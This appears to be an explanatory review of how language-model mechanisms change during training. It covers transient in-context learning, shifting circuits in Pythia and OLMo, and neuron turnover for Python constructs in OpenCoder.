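Many of the heads that stopped doing induction in Pythia and OLMo took on other roles, and the models probably kept their ability to use ordinary context. In controlled experiments, however, a network can lose that ability while its training loss keeps improving. Training rewards correct predictions, and a network may have several ways to make them, so a strategy that formed early can be replaced by one that fits the data slightly better.

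### A task with two solutions

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contains eight images, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the network must predict. Three of the eight show the same character as the query, and three show another character, as a distractor.

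Every character keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can solve the task in two ways. It can find the drawings that match the query and copy their label (in-context learning), or it can store the labels of all 1,600 characters in its weights and recall the right one (in-weights learning). Both give the right answer on every training sequence, so training accuracy can't show which one the network uses.

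To measure in-context learning, the researchers randomly relabelled the characters in each prompt as 0 or 1, so stored labels were useless and guessing would be right 50% of the time. To measure in-weights learning, they left the query's character out of the prompt, so only stored labels could help.

### In-context learning peaks and declines

The standard network had 12 layers and a width of 64, and trained for up to 50 million steps of 32 sequences each. Accuracy on the relabelled prompts climbed above chance, peaked and then declined. Accuracy on prompts without matching drawings rose slowly, and the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had ended training after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so its results showed only the rise.

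The decline is surprising because copying from the prompt was enough to solve every training sequence. Singh and colleagues conjecture that the decline happens because attention weights are never exactly zero, so a head that copies the right label also mixes in a little of the wrong ones. Suppose copying gives the right label a probability of 0.98 and recall gives it 0.999. Both strategies get every answer right, but the loss is 0.020 nats with copying and 0.001 with recall, so training keeps pushing the model towards recall.

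The height of the peak and the speed of the decline depended on the data and the network:

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No clear trend (lower with 18 layers than with 12) | About as steep |
| Greater width | Higher | Gentler |
| More drawings per character (10 to 20) | Higher | Steeper |
| More characters | Higher | Gentler |
| Some characters much more common than others | Much later | Gentler |
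| Extreme version of the same skew | None, as it never emerges | – |
| Moderate penalty on large weights | – | None within the run |

In-context learning also faded when the researchers replaced the drawings with token vectors from the LLaMA language models. With some random seeds it never emerged on these data, but whenever it did, it later declined.

### Competition and weight decay

One explanation is that the two strategies compete for space in the residual stream. The effect of width fits this, since a wider network has more room for both. But wider networks might simply be better at in-context learning. To check, the team trained networks on data that only one of the strategies could solve. Greater width consistently improved recall, but not copying. The higher peaks in wide networks therefore probably come from less interference.

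A learned strategy may also fade because long training favours whichever solution needs smaller weights. Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, or L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss based on the sum of squared weights. With such methods, some small networks that have memorised their training data eventually switch to a general rule, a change known as grokking.

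The networks that lost in-context learning were trained without a penalty on large weights. Adding one stopped the decline for as long as the researchers trained, and at some strengths in-weights learning faded instead. The in-context solution seems to need smaller weights, so weight decay should help preserve it. But a penalty that was too strong brought the decline back without producing any in-weights learning.

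Penalising the MLPs or the image encoder helped, but penalising only the attention weights did not. This suggests that the labels were stored mainly in the MLPs and the image encoder. Fading does not require MLPs, however, since it also happens in a network without them.

Other work explains the change without reference to particular heads. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) attributes it to a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity. It also reports fading in a one-layer transformer that never forms induction heads, so competition over those heads can't be the general cause. According to *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), a network fitting a finite set of training tasks passes through a simplified version of the memorised solution, which happens to approximate the general rule. On this account, in-context learning can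 fade without any competition, because the fit becomes more complete.

### Two strategies that share a layer

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the decline of in-context learning in a network with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each sequence had two labelled drawings and a query, taken from a set of 12,800 characters. Because the network was small, they could see what replaced in-context learning. The network used labels stored in its weights, but only to choose between the labels in the prompt, so it was not relying on recall alone.

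Suppose that in training character X always has the label 24 and Y always has 25. If the query is X, the three strategies give these answers:

| Prompt before the query | Copy the matching drawing's label | Recall freely | Recall among labels in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| X 24, Y 25 (as in training) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| X 0, Y 1 | 0 | 24 | guess |
| X 25, Y 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| C 24, D 9 | guess | 24 | 24 |
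| C 7, D 9 | guess | 24 | guess |

At the end of training, the network chose correctly between the two labels on 98.7% of prompts like the fourth. On prompts like the last, even a run 16 times as long reached only 0.08% accuracy, compared with 0.008% for guessing among all the labels. The paper calls the final strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

In-context learning and the strategy that replaces it use almost the same second layer. Early in training, the first-layer heads attend from each label to the drawing before it, and the second-layer heads find the label whose drawing matches the query, as in ordinary induction. Later, the first-layer heads attend from each label to itself, and the second-layer heads pick out the label that was paired with the query during training.

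To show this, the team gave every checkpoint the second layer of the finished network. After the initial flat stretch of training, each checkpoint behaved almost as it had with its own second layer. When they held the first layer fixed at one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones, behaviour stopped changing. The induction heads remained after the strategy they were part of had faded, so comparing only the second layer's weights across checkpoints would have missed the change in strategy.

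The shared layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. When the researchers reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so that only copying could work, the network struggled to learn. When they gave it the finished second layer from an ordinary run, it learned quickly. A second layer from a network trained only on prompts like the fourth row also worked, but only if they took it between roughly 10 and 32 million sequences into training. Once the rival strategy had fully formed, switching to the ordinary data did not bring in-context learning back.

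In-context learning therefore emerges because it is useful, because half of its circuit forms as the competing strategy develops, and because the other half forms faster. But it is not a necessary step toward the competing strategy, which developed much as usual when the first-layer heads were blocked from attending to the previous token.

### A model of the race

Singh and colleagues capture these dynamics with four vectors that gradient descent adjusts. Vectors *b* and *c* stand for the shared second layer, *a* for the first layer in its in-context role, and *d* for the first layer in its rival role. The loss is

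*L* = (*E*₁ + *μ*) · *E*₂ + *α*‖*a*‖²‖*d*‖²

*E*₁ is the squared error of the in-context mechanism, which depends on the product of *a*, *b* and *c*. *E*₂ is the squared error of the rival mechanism, which has *d* in place of *a*. The last term penalises having both *a* and *d*. The number *μ* makes the in-context solution slightly worse in the long run. The rival is slower to learn because *d* has 160 entries, while *a* has 20.

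With *μ* = 0.1 and errors scaled so that an unlearned mechanism has an error of 1, the first factor and the product both start at 1.1. Learning *a*, *b* and *c* cuts the product to 0.1, and only *d* can remove the rest. As *d* approaches its target, *E*₂ falls to 0, and so does the product, regardless of *E*₁. The only pressure left on *a* is the penalty, which drives it to 0.

If *μ* is 0, learning *a* is enough to bring the loss to 0, and in-context learning stays. The researchers tried to create this condition in a real network by putting the query drawing in the prompt, so that the match was exact. In-context learning then lasted in the small network. In the 12-layer network it showed no sign of decline, although it had not fully faded in the comparison run by then either. The fade therefore depends on the data as much as on the architecture.

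### Syntactic attention in BERT

An early structure can also last while competing with something better. As BERT learns to fill in masked words, some of its heads come to attend to a word's grammatical neighbours, such as a verb's object. This pattern is called syntactic attention structure. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) measured it by choosing the best head for each grammatical relation and counting how often that head's strongest attention fell on the right word. In three runs, this score jumped early in training, alongside a steep drop in loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP, a test that pairs correct sentences with slightly ungrammatical ones, rose sharply soon afterwards.

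The researchers then added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatical neighbours. The results are averages over three seeds:

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
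| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training made the model worse at grammar, so the model needs it, or something closely tied to it. But suppressing it only briefly gave a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps. While the penalty that suppresses the structure is active, the model develops another strategy, which seems to rely more on distant words, and its loss starts to drop steeply at about step 6,000. Removing the penalty during that drop produced the worst models. When the suppression lasted much longer, the jump in syntactic attention never happened.

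The benefit of the brief suppression had disappeared by 300,000 steps, but the models still differed. Their predictions were further from those of ordinary runs than two ordinary runs' predictions were from each other, even though their CKA similarity to ordinary runs approached the level between ordinary runs with different seeds. A change during the first 1% of this training had a lasting effect on the outputs that the CKA score did not show, but the effect was small and, on these measures, harmless.

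### A wrong preference in early Pythia

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that models trained on natural text can temporarily prefer the wrong name when completing a sentence. In prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is Mary. At step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, Pythia 160M preferred Mary to John on only 32% of such prompts, well below the 50% expected by chance. By the end of training it was nearly always right. Meanwhile, its loss on general text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The dip also appeared in all nine other 160M runs they examined, which varied the seed, the data order or the initial weights.

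Part of the cause is a set of heads that copy the repeated name. At step 2,000, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of 21 heads with their average output on prompts without a repeated name. This moved the model's preference towards the right answer. When they changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, their output favored the new name, which is evidence that the heads were copying.

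The other part is a head that the early model barely uses. In the finished model, head 9 in layer 8 puts 93% of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's score. The head put under 1% of its attention there at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. Transplanting its final weights into the step-2,000 model closed 35% of the gap between the early and final preferences. Corresponding transplants closed 68% of the gap in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model.

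Information at the second mention also went from hurting the model's answers to helping them. Replacing the activations there with random vectors improved the answers at step 2,000 but ruined them at the end of training. Because this replaces the whole activation, it can't show which feature was responsible.

The evidence is weaker for other model families. In two GPT-2 runs and OLMo-1B, similar interventions helped early in training and hurt later, but the early benefit in OLMo was tiny, and Dahiya and Blondin do not claim that the same circuit was responsible. They also don't explain why copying develops first. Their results could occur even if the copying heads didn't fade, since a late-forming head that outweighs them would be enough to correct the behaviour.

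### What carries over to ordinary pretraining

In 2023, Singh and colleagues noted that no one had yet documented the fade in large language models, and none of the later work described here shows one losing in-context learning altogether while it trains on natural text. The difference in data is a good explanation. In the two-layer network, the rival strategy had taken over by about 20 million sequences. By then each character had been the query about 1,600 times on average, so its label was easy to recall. Natural text keeps introducing things that a model cannot have stored and can predict only from context, such as the name of a new character in a story or a variable in an unfamiliar program. The steady benefit that Olsson and colleagues measured and the late rise in OLMo-2's retrieval heads fit this explanation.

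The synthetic result may carry over better for common facts, because a model that sees the same association thousands of times can stop relying on the prompt for it. The model could then shift from using the prompt to using its weights one fact at a time. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyse a simplified model with a gate that chooses between an in-context and an in-weights predictor, and identify data under which in-context learning emerges and later disappears. They also produced similar behaviour in a full language model, but did so by fine-tuning it on selected prompts.

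Several studies of pretraining report partial declines:

- In-context learning fluctuated during the pretraining of MiniCPM-2B and Amber-7B, according to *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024). The ability to recognise a familiar task from examples and the ability to learn a new one from them moved in opposite directions.
- Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, found eight tasks on which Pythia 12B got worse with training. One asks the model to break off a repeating pattern, so a falling score there may mean that copying had become too strong rather than too weak.
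- *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) describes grammatical rules, stored in the weights, that rise and then fall within a single run even though the mix of text stays the same. How often the evidence for a rule appears affects its fate, and editing the training text can change it.

The closest match to the synthetic fade is probably Xu's finding that Pythia and OLMo models end training with low accuracy on random-token induction. Random strings are rare in natural text, so training does little to preserve that form of copying. A more direct test would give each checkpoint of an open model prompts that contradict facts it has stored, as in the third row of the character table, and include both common and rare facts. If the synthetic account applies, reliance on the prompt should rise and then fall for common facts but last for rare ones.

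## Circuits that keep their function while their parts change

In the synthetic tasks of the previous section, a network replaced one strategy with another. In pretrained language models, the strategy often stays roughly the same while the heads and neurons that carry it out change. To detect this, researchers find the circuit for a task separately at each checkpoint and compare the circuits. The result depends on how they find the circuits and how they compare them.

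### Finding a circuit at one checkpoint

Circuit-finding methods treat the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and the edges are the paths through the residual stream from one component's output to a later component. The methods also need pairs of prompts that differ only in what matters for the task. In indirect-object identification, the name-completion task that Dahiya and Blondin used, the clean prompt mentions John and Mary and then repeats John, so the right answer is Mary. The corrupted prompt repeats Mary instead, so the right answer is John.

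Activation patching runs the model on the clean prompt but gives one component the activation it had on the corrupted prompt. If the model's preference for Mary falls, that component carried information about which name was repeated. Doing this for every edge at every checkpoint would take too long, so Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used an approximation called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). An edge from component *u* to component *v* gets the score

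*S* = (*z*′ − *z*) · *g*

where *z* and *z*′ are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts, and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of *v*. If *z*′ − *z* is (−2, 1) and *g* is (−0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.7, so corrupting that edge would raise the loss by about 0.7. EAP-IG averages *g* over several points between the two prompts, because the gradient at the clean prompt can be close to zero when the model is already sure of its answer.

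Tigges and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring edges that reproduced at least 80% of the whole model's performance while every other edge carried corrupted activations. A common formula for this share, which is called faithfulness, is

*F* = (*M*(circuit) − *M*(nothing)) / (*M*(whole model) − *M*(nothing))

where *M* is the model's score on the task and "nothing" means that every edge is corrupted. If the whole model prefers Mary by 4 points, the fully corrupted model prefers John by 4, and the circuit alone prefers Mary by 2.4, then *F* is 6.4/8, or 0.8.

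A strict cutoff can make a circuit look less stable than it is. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that the circuit a method finds can depend heavily on the performance measure and the threshold. Its alternative is a "soft circuit", which assigns a number to every edge instead of classifying each one as in or out of the circuit. Xu likewise notes that some induction heads joined or left the circuit because they stayed near the cutoff of 50.

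### Comparing two circuits

The simplest way to compare two circuits is the Jaccard similarity, the number of components they share divided by the number of distinct components in the two combined. Xu computed the same measure for induction heads. Two circuits of 20 components that share 15 have a similarity of 15/25, or 0.6. Pythia 1B has 144 components (128 heads and 16 MLPs), and two random sets of 20 would have a similarity of about 0.07.

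Jaccard similarity has two weaknesses when applied to checkpoints. It falls when a circuit shrinks, so a circuit that loses half of its 42 neurons and gains none scores 0.5 against the earlier checkpoint. Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints can also hide gradual change, as with CKA. A circuit that replaces five of its 20 components at each checkpoint scores 0.6 every time, yet may have none of its original components after four checkpoints.

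Researchers can also check whether the components still perform the same steps. They classify heads by what they do, such as copying a name, and test the connections between the types with path patching. Path patching changes one component's activation, lets the change reach the output only through chosen later components, and measures the effect. Because heads are classified by function, a circuit can have the same algorithm at two checkpoints even if the heads are different.

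### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of this kind in ordinary decoder language models, following Pythia models over their full 300 billion tokens of training. They tested four tasks:

- *Indirect-object identification*: choosing the name that the sentence has not repeated.
- *Gendered pronouns*: continuing a sentence about Paul with "he" rather than "she".
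- *Greater-than*: completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
- *Subject-verb agreement*: continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is".

They measured performance in models with up to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. Models of different sizes learned each task after similar numbers of tokens, and all but the 70M model reached about the same final performance. Above a certain size, larger models learned no faster, and on the indirect-object task the 6.9B and 12B models learned more slowly than the mid-sized ones.

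The heads that the tasks rely on appeared around the same time as the abilities. Induction heads emerged in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

At the end of training, the circuit for indirect objects had three stages:

1. Induction heads, and duplicate-token heads in most models, detect which name has occurred before.
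2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads copy the other name, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each stage came from heads of the expected types. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final stage, and it stayed roughly level after the circuit formed. They checked every checkpoint for Pythia 160M and about a third of the checkpoints for the larger models.

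The individual heads were less stable. In Pythia 160M, layer 4 head 6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through the run. Near the end of training, the model's main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a series (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), also lost its role, while another head in layer 11 took on more of it. Performance on the tasks barely changed. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the model may compensate for such losses automatically, but they did not test this.

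Their case for a stable algorithm has limits. The test for first-stage heads required only above-average induction or duplicate-token scores, and a 50% share leaves room for other mechanisms. The measurements also start after all the head types have appeared, so Dahiya and Blondin's finding that Pythia 160M prefers the wrong name at step 2,000 is compatible with a stable algorithm later in training.

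In another model family, a late stage of training reduced the model's reliance on its circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. From 9 billion tokens to the end of the main run, a circuit for indirect objects had a necessity of 50 to 70%, so the model depended heavily on it. Necessity was only 9 to 13% at two checkpoints trained on about 51 billion additional tokens of curated text with a falling learning rate. Other components may have learned to do the same work. Accuracy on this task also changed more during training than on most others, so the function was not constant. Tigges and colleagues argue that circuit analyses should still apply after further training, but this result is a reason to recheck them when the data and learning rate change.

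### Subject-verb agreement moves to another head

Tigges and colleagues treated each MLP as a single node, which hides any change among the thousands of neurons inside it. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) looked inside the MLPs. They tracked subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B and ten seeds of Pythia 410M, using pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". A model got a pair right only if it preferred "is" after the singular subject and "are" after the plural one.

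Up to step 512, the models preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, so all were less than 2% accurate. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of the 410M models was 96.9%, and Pythia 1B was 99.0% accurate. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen slightly to 91.7% and 94.8%. The errors of the final 1B model came from sentences in which a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb.

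Yao and colleagues measured a component's contribution using the agreement gap *G*, the average log ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's. Necessity is the share of *G* that disappears when they replace the component's activations with their average. Sufficiency measures how far the model moves towards the opposite verb when they give the component its activations from the paired sentence.

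For example, the gap in the final 1B model is 3.48 on the original sentences and −3.48 on the paired sentences when both are scored against the same verb. Ablating a circuit of 18 neurons and one head lowers the gap to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity is (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48, or 78%. Swapping in the circuit's activations from the paired sentences changes the gap to −2.29, so its sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48), or 83%.

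At each checkpoint, the researchers also ranked the neurons active at the subject and estimated how many of the top ones they needed to reach 50% on both measures. The next table shows this count for Pythia 1B and the scores of the three main heads that carry the subject's grammatical number to the point where the model predicts the verb. Each head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.

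| Step | Neurons needed | Layer 15 head 7 | Layer 15 head 2 | Layer 13 head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The head that contributed most at step 2,000 contributed almost nothing by the end, while the model's accuracy stayed high. The set of neurons was more stable. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 had been among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. Many neurons stayed in the set but began sending their signal through a different head. Blocking one head at a time showed that neurons that first used layer 15 head 7 gradually switched to layer 13 head 7.

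The ten 410M models varied more. They needed between 345 and 766 neurons at step 2,000, and eight of them needed between 6 and 58 at the end. The decline was uneven, and some sets grew again late in training. The leading head changed in six of the ten models, and none of the ten had the same three strongest heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000.

The other two 410M models had sudden spikes in training loss, at about steps 83,000 and 123,000. Seed 3 needed 12 neurons for agreement at step 50,000 and 30 different ones at the end, although its agreement performance did not drop during the spike. This is the clearest case in the study of a model replacing its neurons while keeping the ability. Seed 4 lost much of the ability, relearned it and finished with 255 neurons, only one of which came from its earlier set of 35.

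### The scaffold hypothesis

Yao and colleagues suggest that the first circuit forms partly by chance, from whatever features happen to help with agreement, then acts as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised circuit. They present this as a hypothesis for future work and do not explain why the circuit shrinks.

Most of the neurons in the later circuit came from the earlier one, which fits the idea that the early circuit is a scaffold for the later one. But the same overlap would appear if a few good neurons learned the task early and the others dropped out without having helped them. The main head in the final 1B model contributed very little at step 2,000, so it is not simply what remains of the early circuit. An experiment could suppress the two layer 15 heads from early in training and test whether layer 13 head 7 still takes over. In Singh and colleagues' synthetic task, the later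 strategy developed much as usual when they blocked the earlier one, so an early solution is not always a scaffold for its replacement.

### Semantic roles

A semantic role is the part a word plays in an event, such as the location or the instrument. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, built prompts that differ only in the phrase that signals the role. "The courier delivered the package to the" should end with a destination such as "office", while "The courier delivered the package with the" should end with an instrument such as "truck". They studied eight roles in Pythia models and a Llama model. At each checkpoint, they scored edges with EAP-IG and kept the 200 with the highest scores.

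In the final checkpoint of Pythia 1B, 20 nodes accounted for 89 to 92% of the attribution in each of the four roles the paper reports in detail. The paper counts a circuit as necessary from the first step at which ablating it consistently hurt performance, and its nodes as settled once the top 20 had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.6 between neighbouring checkpoints at least twice in a row.

| Role | Ablation consistently hurts from | Top 20 nodes settle at |
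|---|---|---|
| Instrument | step 32 | step 128 |
| Location | step 128 | step 128 |
| Time | step 512 | step 5,000 |
| Beneficiary | never by their criterion | step 50,000 |

In these timings, structure became necessary before it settled or at the same time, although the paper sometimes describes it as settling first. The edge weights kept shifting until the end of training, after the main nodes had settled. Faithfulness also fluctuated widely, especially for the beneficiary role, so a circuit with stable nodes did not always reproduce the model's behaviour equally well.

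The earliest dates are uncertain. At step 32, Pythia 1B has trained on only about 67 million tokens, or 0.02% of its full run. The early circuits may capture something simpler than semantic roles, such as which nouns tend to follow "with the". Because the method keeps a fixed number of edges, it also produces a circuit at every checkpoint, even in an untrained model.

The overlap rule could also make the nodes look more stable than they are. Pythia 1B has only 16 MLPs. If 15 of them were always among the top 20 nodes, the other five nodes could all change at every checkpoint and the circuit would still score 0.6.

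Aljaafari and colleagues could not pin down a single turning point, and they conclude from this that the circuits develop gradually. Their confidence intervals were very wide, running from step 128 to step 114,000 for the time role. For the instrument role, the best estimate was step 50,000, which was outside the interval ending at step 10,000. This suggests that the method cannot locate a turning point reliably, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that there was none.

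### Why the studies disagree about stability

Some of the disagreement comes from whether nodes or edges are compared. Nodes can stay the same while edges change, as when the agreement neurons switched heads. Weighting also affects which look more stable. Tigges and colleagues found that overlap with the final circuit rose more smoothly when they weighted edges by their scores than when they counted nodes equally. If a circuit of 40 nodes replaces one head, the unweighted node overlap is still 39/41, or 0.95, even if that head accounted for half of the effect.

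Circuit stability also varies with task and model size. In Tigges and colleagues' study, larger models generally had more stable circuits, but the circuit for gendered pronouns changed considerably late in training. Uneven checkpoint spacing distorts comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints, as it does for CKA. Steps 32 and 128 are about 200 million tokens apart, while steps 18,000 and 50,000 are 67 billion tokens apart, so nodes can pass a stability test more easily early in the run.

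Each study also implies a different standard for when a model has replaced a circuit. The last column shows the result of applying each standard to the agreement circuit in Pythia 1B.

| Study | What would count as replacement | Likely verdict on the agreement circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Heads of other types take over a stage of the algorithm | Preserved, since a head still carries the subject's number to the verb |
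| Yao and colleagues | A different head leads, or few of the earlier neurons remain | Leading head replaced, most of the later neurons kept |
| Aljaafari and colleagues | Fewer than 15 of the top 20 nodes carry over to the next checkpoint | Preserved, if only a few heads change at a time |

Whether the algorithm stayed the same depends on how finely one describes it. At a coarse level, both circuits detect the subject's number, move it and use it to choose a verb. At a finer level, the final circuit has an additional processing step, in which eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 read the output of layer 13 head 7 and adjust the choice of verb. The earlier route had little or no room for this step because it used heads in layer 15, the last layer of Pythia 1B, where hardly any neurons can process what the heads write.

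## Neurons that change while the concept stays readable

Neuroscientists call it representational drift when the neurons that carry a piece of information change while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, analysed recordings from the parietal cortex of mice that kept running a virtual maze they had already learned. Of the neurons that responded strongly to particular places in the maze, 60% changed their preferred place within two weeks and 80% within 30 days. On any single day, a weighted sum of the recorded neurons still gave the mouse's position to within about half a metre. Weights fitted on one day were less accurate on other days, and the error grew with the interval.

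*Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) reserves the term "representational drift" for changes that do not revert and that occur without any change in performance, sensory input or movement. These conditions are hard to guarantee in an animal, and *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* mentions that some apparent drift may come from behaviour that varied between recording sessions. With a language model, a researcher can show every checkpoint exactly the same prompts.

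### Choosing the neurons for a "for" loop

Wilam's study of OpenCoder-1.5B is the most detailed search for drift in a language model so far. It follows 169 Python constructs, each of which is one piece of the language, such as the keyword "for" or the built-in function "len", through the run's 35 checkpoints. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, describes how to pick the neurons for each construct:

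1. Generate 720 prompts that use the construct, such as real "for" loops. Draw the variable names, nesting and surrounding code at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files.
2. Generate 720 prompts in which the same token does something else, for example inside a comment or a string.
3. Record each neuron's activation at that token, in units of the neuron's usual spread on ordinary code.
4. Subtract the average over the second set from the average over the first.

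Suppose a neuron usually has an activation of 3, with a spread of 0.5. If it averages 4.5 on real loops and 3.5 on the word "for" in comments, those averages are 3 and 1 spreads above its usual activation, so its score is the difference, 2. The 5% of neurons with the highest scores, 7,373 in all, are the construct's carriers.

To measure noise, Wilam generated all the prompts a second time with new names and surroundings. At a trained checkpoint, the carrier sets from the two versions share about 84% of their members, compared with 5% for two random sets. About 16% of a set therefore changes when only the prompts change, and Wilam subtracts this 16% from every change between checkpoints.

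### Three timescales

The loss settled first. For 16 of the constructs, Python's grammar largely fixes the next token at certain positions, such as the colon after "for x in y". Wilam tracked 24 loss curves at such positions. Between 4.19 and 84 billion tokens, in the first 4% of the run, 15 curves fell, six stayed flat and three rose. Over the remaining 96%, 20 stayed flat, four rose and none fell.

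"Settled" has a narrow meaning here, because the model's loss on its whole corpus kept falling. On a side branch where the learning rate decayed, seven of 23 curves also ended clearly below their earlier plateaus, although the data changed at the same time.

The model came to rely on the carriers more slowly. The table gives the median extra loss from ablating them, compared with ablating random sets of the same size.

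| Neurons removed | Tokens trained when removed | Extra loss compared with random sets (95% interval) | Constructs above the random average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current carriers | 4.19 billion | 0.06 nats (0.02 to 0.14) | 12 of 16 |
| Current carriers | 84 billion | 0.25 nats (0.03 to 0.66) | 14 of 16 |
| Current carriers | 2.03 trillion | 0.40 nats (0.10 to 0.70) | 14 of 16 |
| Carriers from 84 billion tokens | 2.03 trillion | 0.14 nats (−0.01 to 0.42) | 10 of 14 |

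The growth up to 84 billion tokens is fairly convincing. The later growth from 0.25 to 0.40 is less certain, because the two intervals overlap almost completely. The effect also varies widely between constructs. Removing the carriers for "try" raised the loss by 5.95 nats more than removing a random set. But at the end of training, removing a construct's carriers did more damage than removing any of 320 random sets for only eight of the 16 constructs.

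Only 14% of the neurons that were carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end. Removing the old set from the finished model (last row of the table) did not do reliably more damage than removing a random set, and it did 0.28 nats less damage than removing the current set. So a researcher who identified the important neurons at 4% of the run and ablated them in the finished model would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model had no specialised neurons for the task.

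The carrier set never stabilized for any of the 169 constructs. The table shows the median share of carriers that left the set between two checkpoints, after subtracting the 16% noise.

| Distance between checkpoints | Part of the run | First reading | Last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 4.19 to 84 billion tokens | 54% | 19% |
| 20,000–30,000 steps | after 84 billion tokens | 40% | 30% |
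| 50,000–100,000 steps | after 84 billion tokens | 53% | 35% |

Turnover slowed throughout training but stayed well above the noise. The 5% cutoff does not explain this, since turnover followed much the same pattern in sets of 744 to 14,424 neurons. The direction formed by all 147,456 scores also kept changing, though by less as training went on.

A linear probe does not reveal these changes. Wilam fitted new probes at several checkpoints to tell real uses of a construct from other uses of its token. Their median accuracy was 65% on an untrained network and at least 99.8% at every trained checkpoint tested. The construct therefore stays readable, but these results do not show whether a probe fitted at an earlier checkpoint would still work at a later one. Decoders partly failed that test in Rule and colleagues' mice. Accuracy was also too close to 100% to show whether the information became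 easier or harder to read between trained checkpoints.

### What "none of 169" rules out

Wilam had predicted that most carrier sets would settle before the end of the run. A set counted as settled if the share of carriers it kept from one checkpoint to a later one rose above a threshold, normally 70%, and stayed there.

Wilam tested whether this rule could detect settling by adding artificial settlings to the measured curves. The rule found about 99% of abrupt settlings at every date tried, from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, and raised no false alarms in 338 unedited curves. It also found nearly all the gradual settlings up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 or 1.5 trillion. The null result therefore rules out sudden settling at the tested dates and slow settling in roughly the first quarter of the run. A slow approach to stability after that would look much like the continuing fall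 in turnover that Wilam observed.

Wilam also changed the rule after seeing the data. The original rule, fixed in advance, dated 12 constructs as settling at 1.527 trillion tokens because of an end-of-run effect. The last checkpoints can be compared only with close neighbours, which always share more carriers. Wilam then sensibly required two ways of choosing the comparison checkpoint to agree, and at least two checkpoints to follow the crossing.

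### Neurons that come back

Neurons that leave a carrier set often return to it. Wilam counted 18 million departures between neighbouring checkpoints, and 57% ended in a return to the same set. Among comparable neurons that were outside the set at the same moment, 17% joined it later. The median absence was 10,000 steps. Small fluctuations around the cutoff can't explain this, because in 92.5% of departures the neuron's score fell by more than the difference between the two versions of the prompts.

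The full sets of neurons did not recur. For 167 of the 169 constructs, each checkpoint's set was always most similar to that of an adjacent checkpoint. If the model were switching between a few fixed sets, some distant checkpoints would match closely. Wilam interprets this to mean that each construct has a larger pool of neurons that can carry it, and that the 5% set at any checkpoint is a changing sample from that pool.

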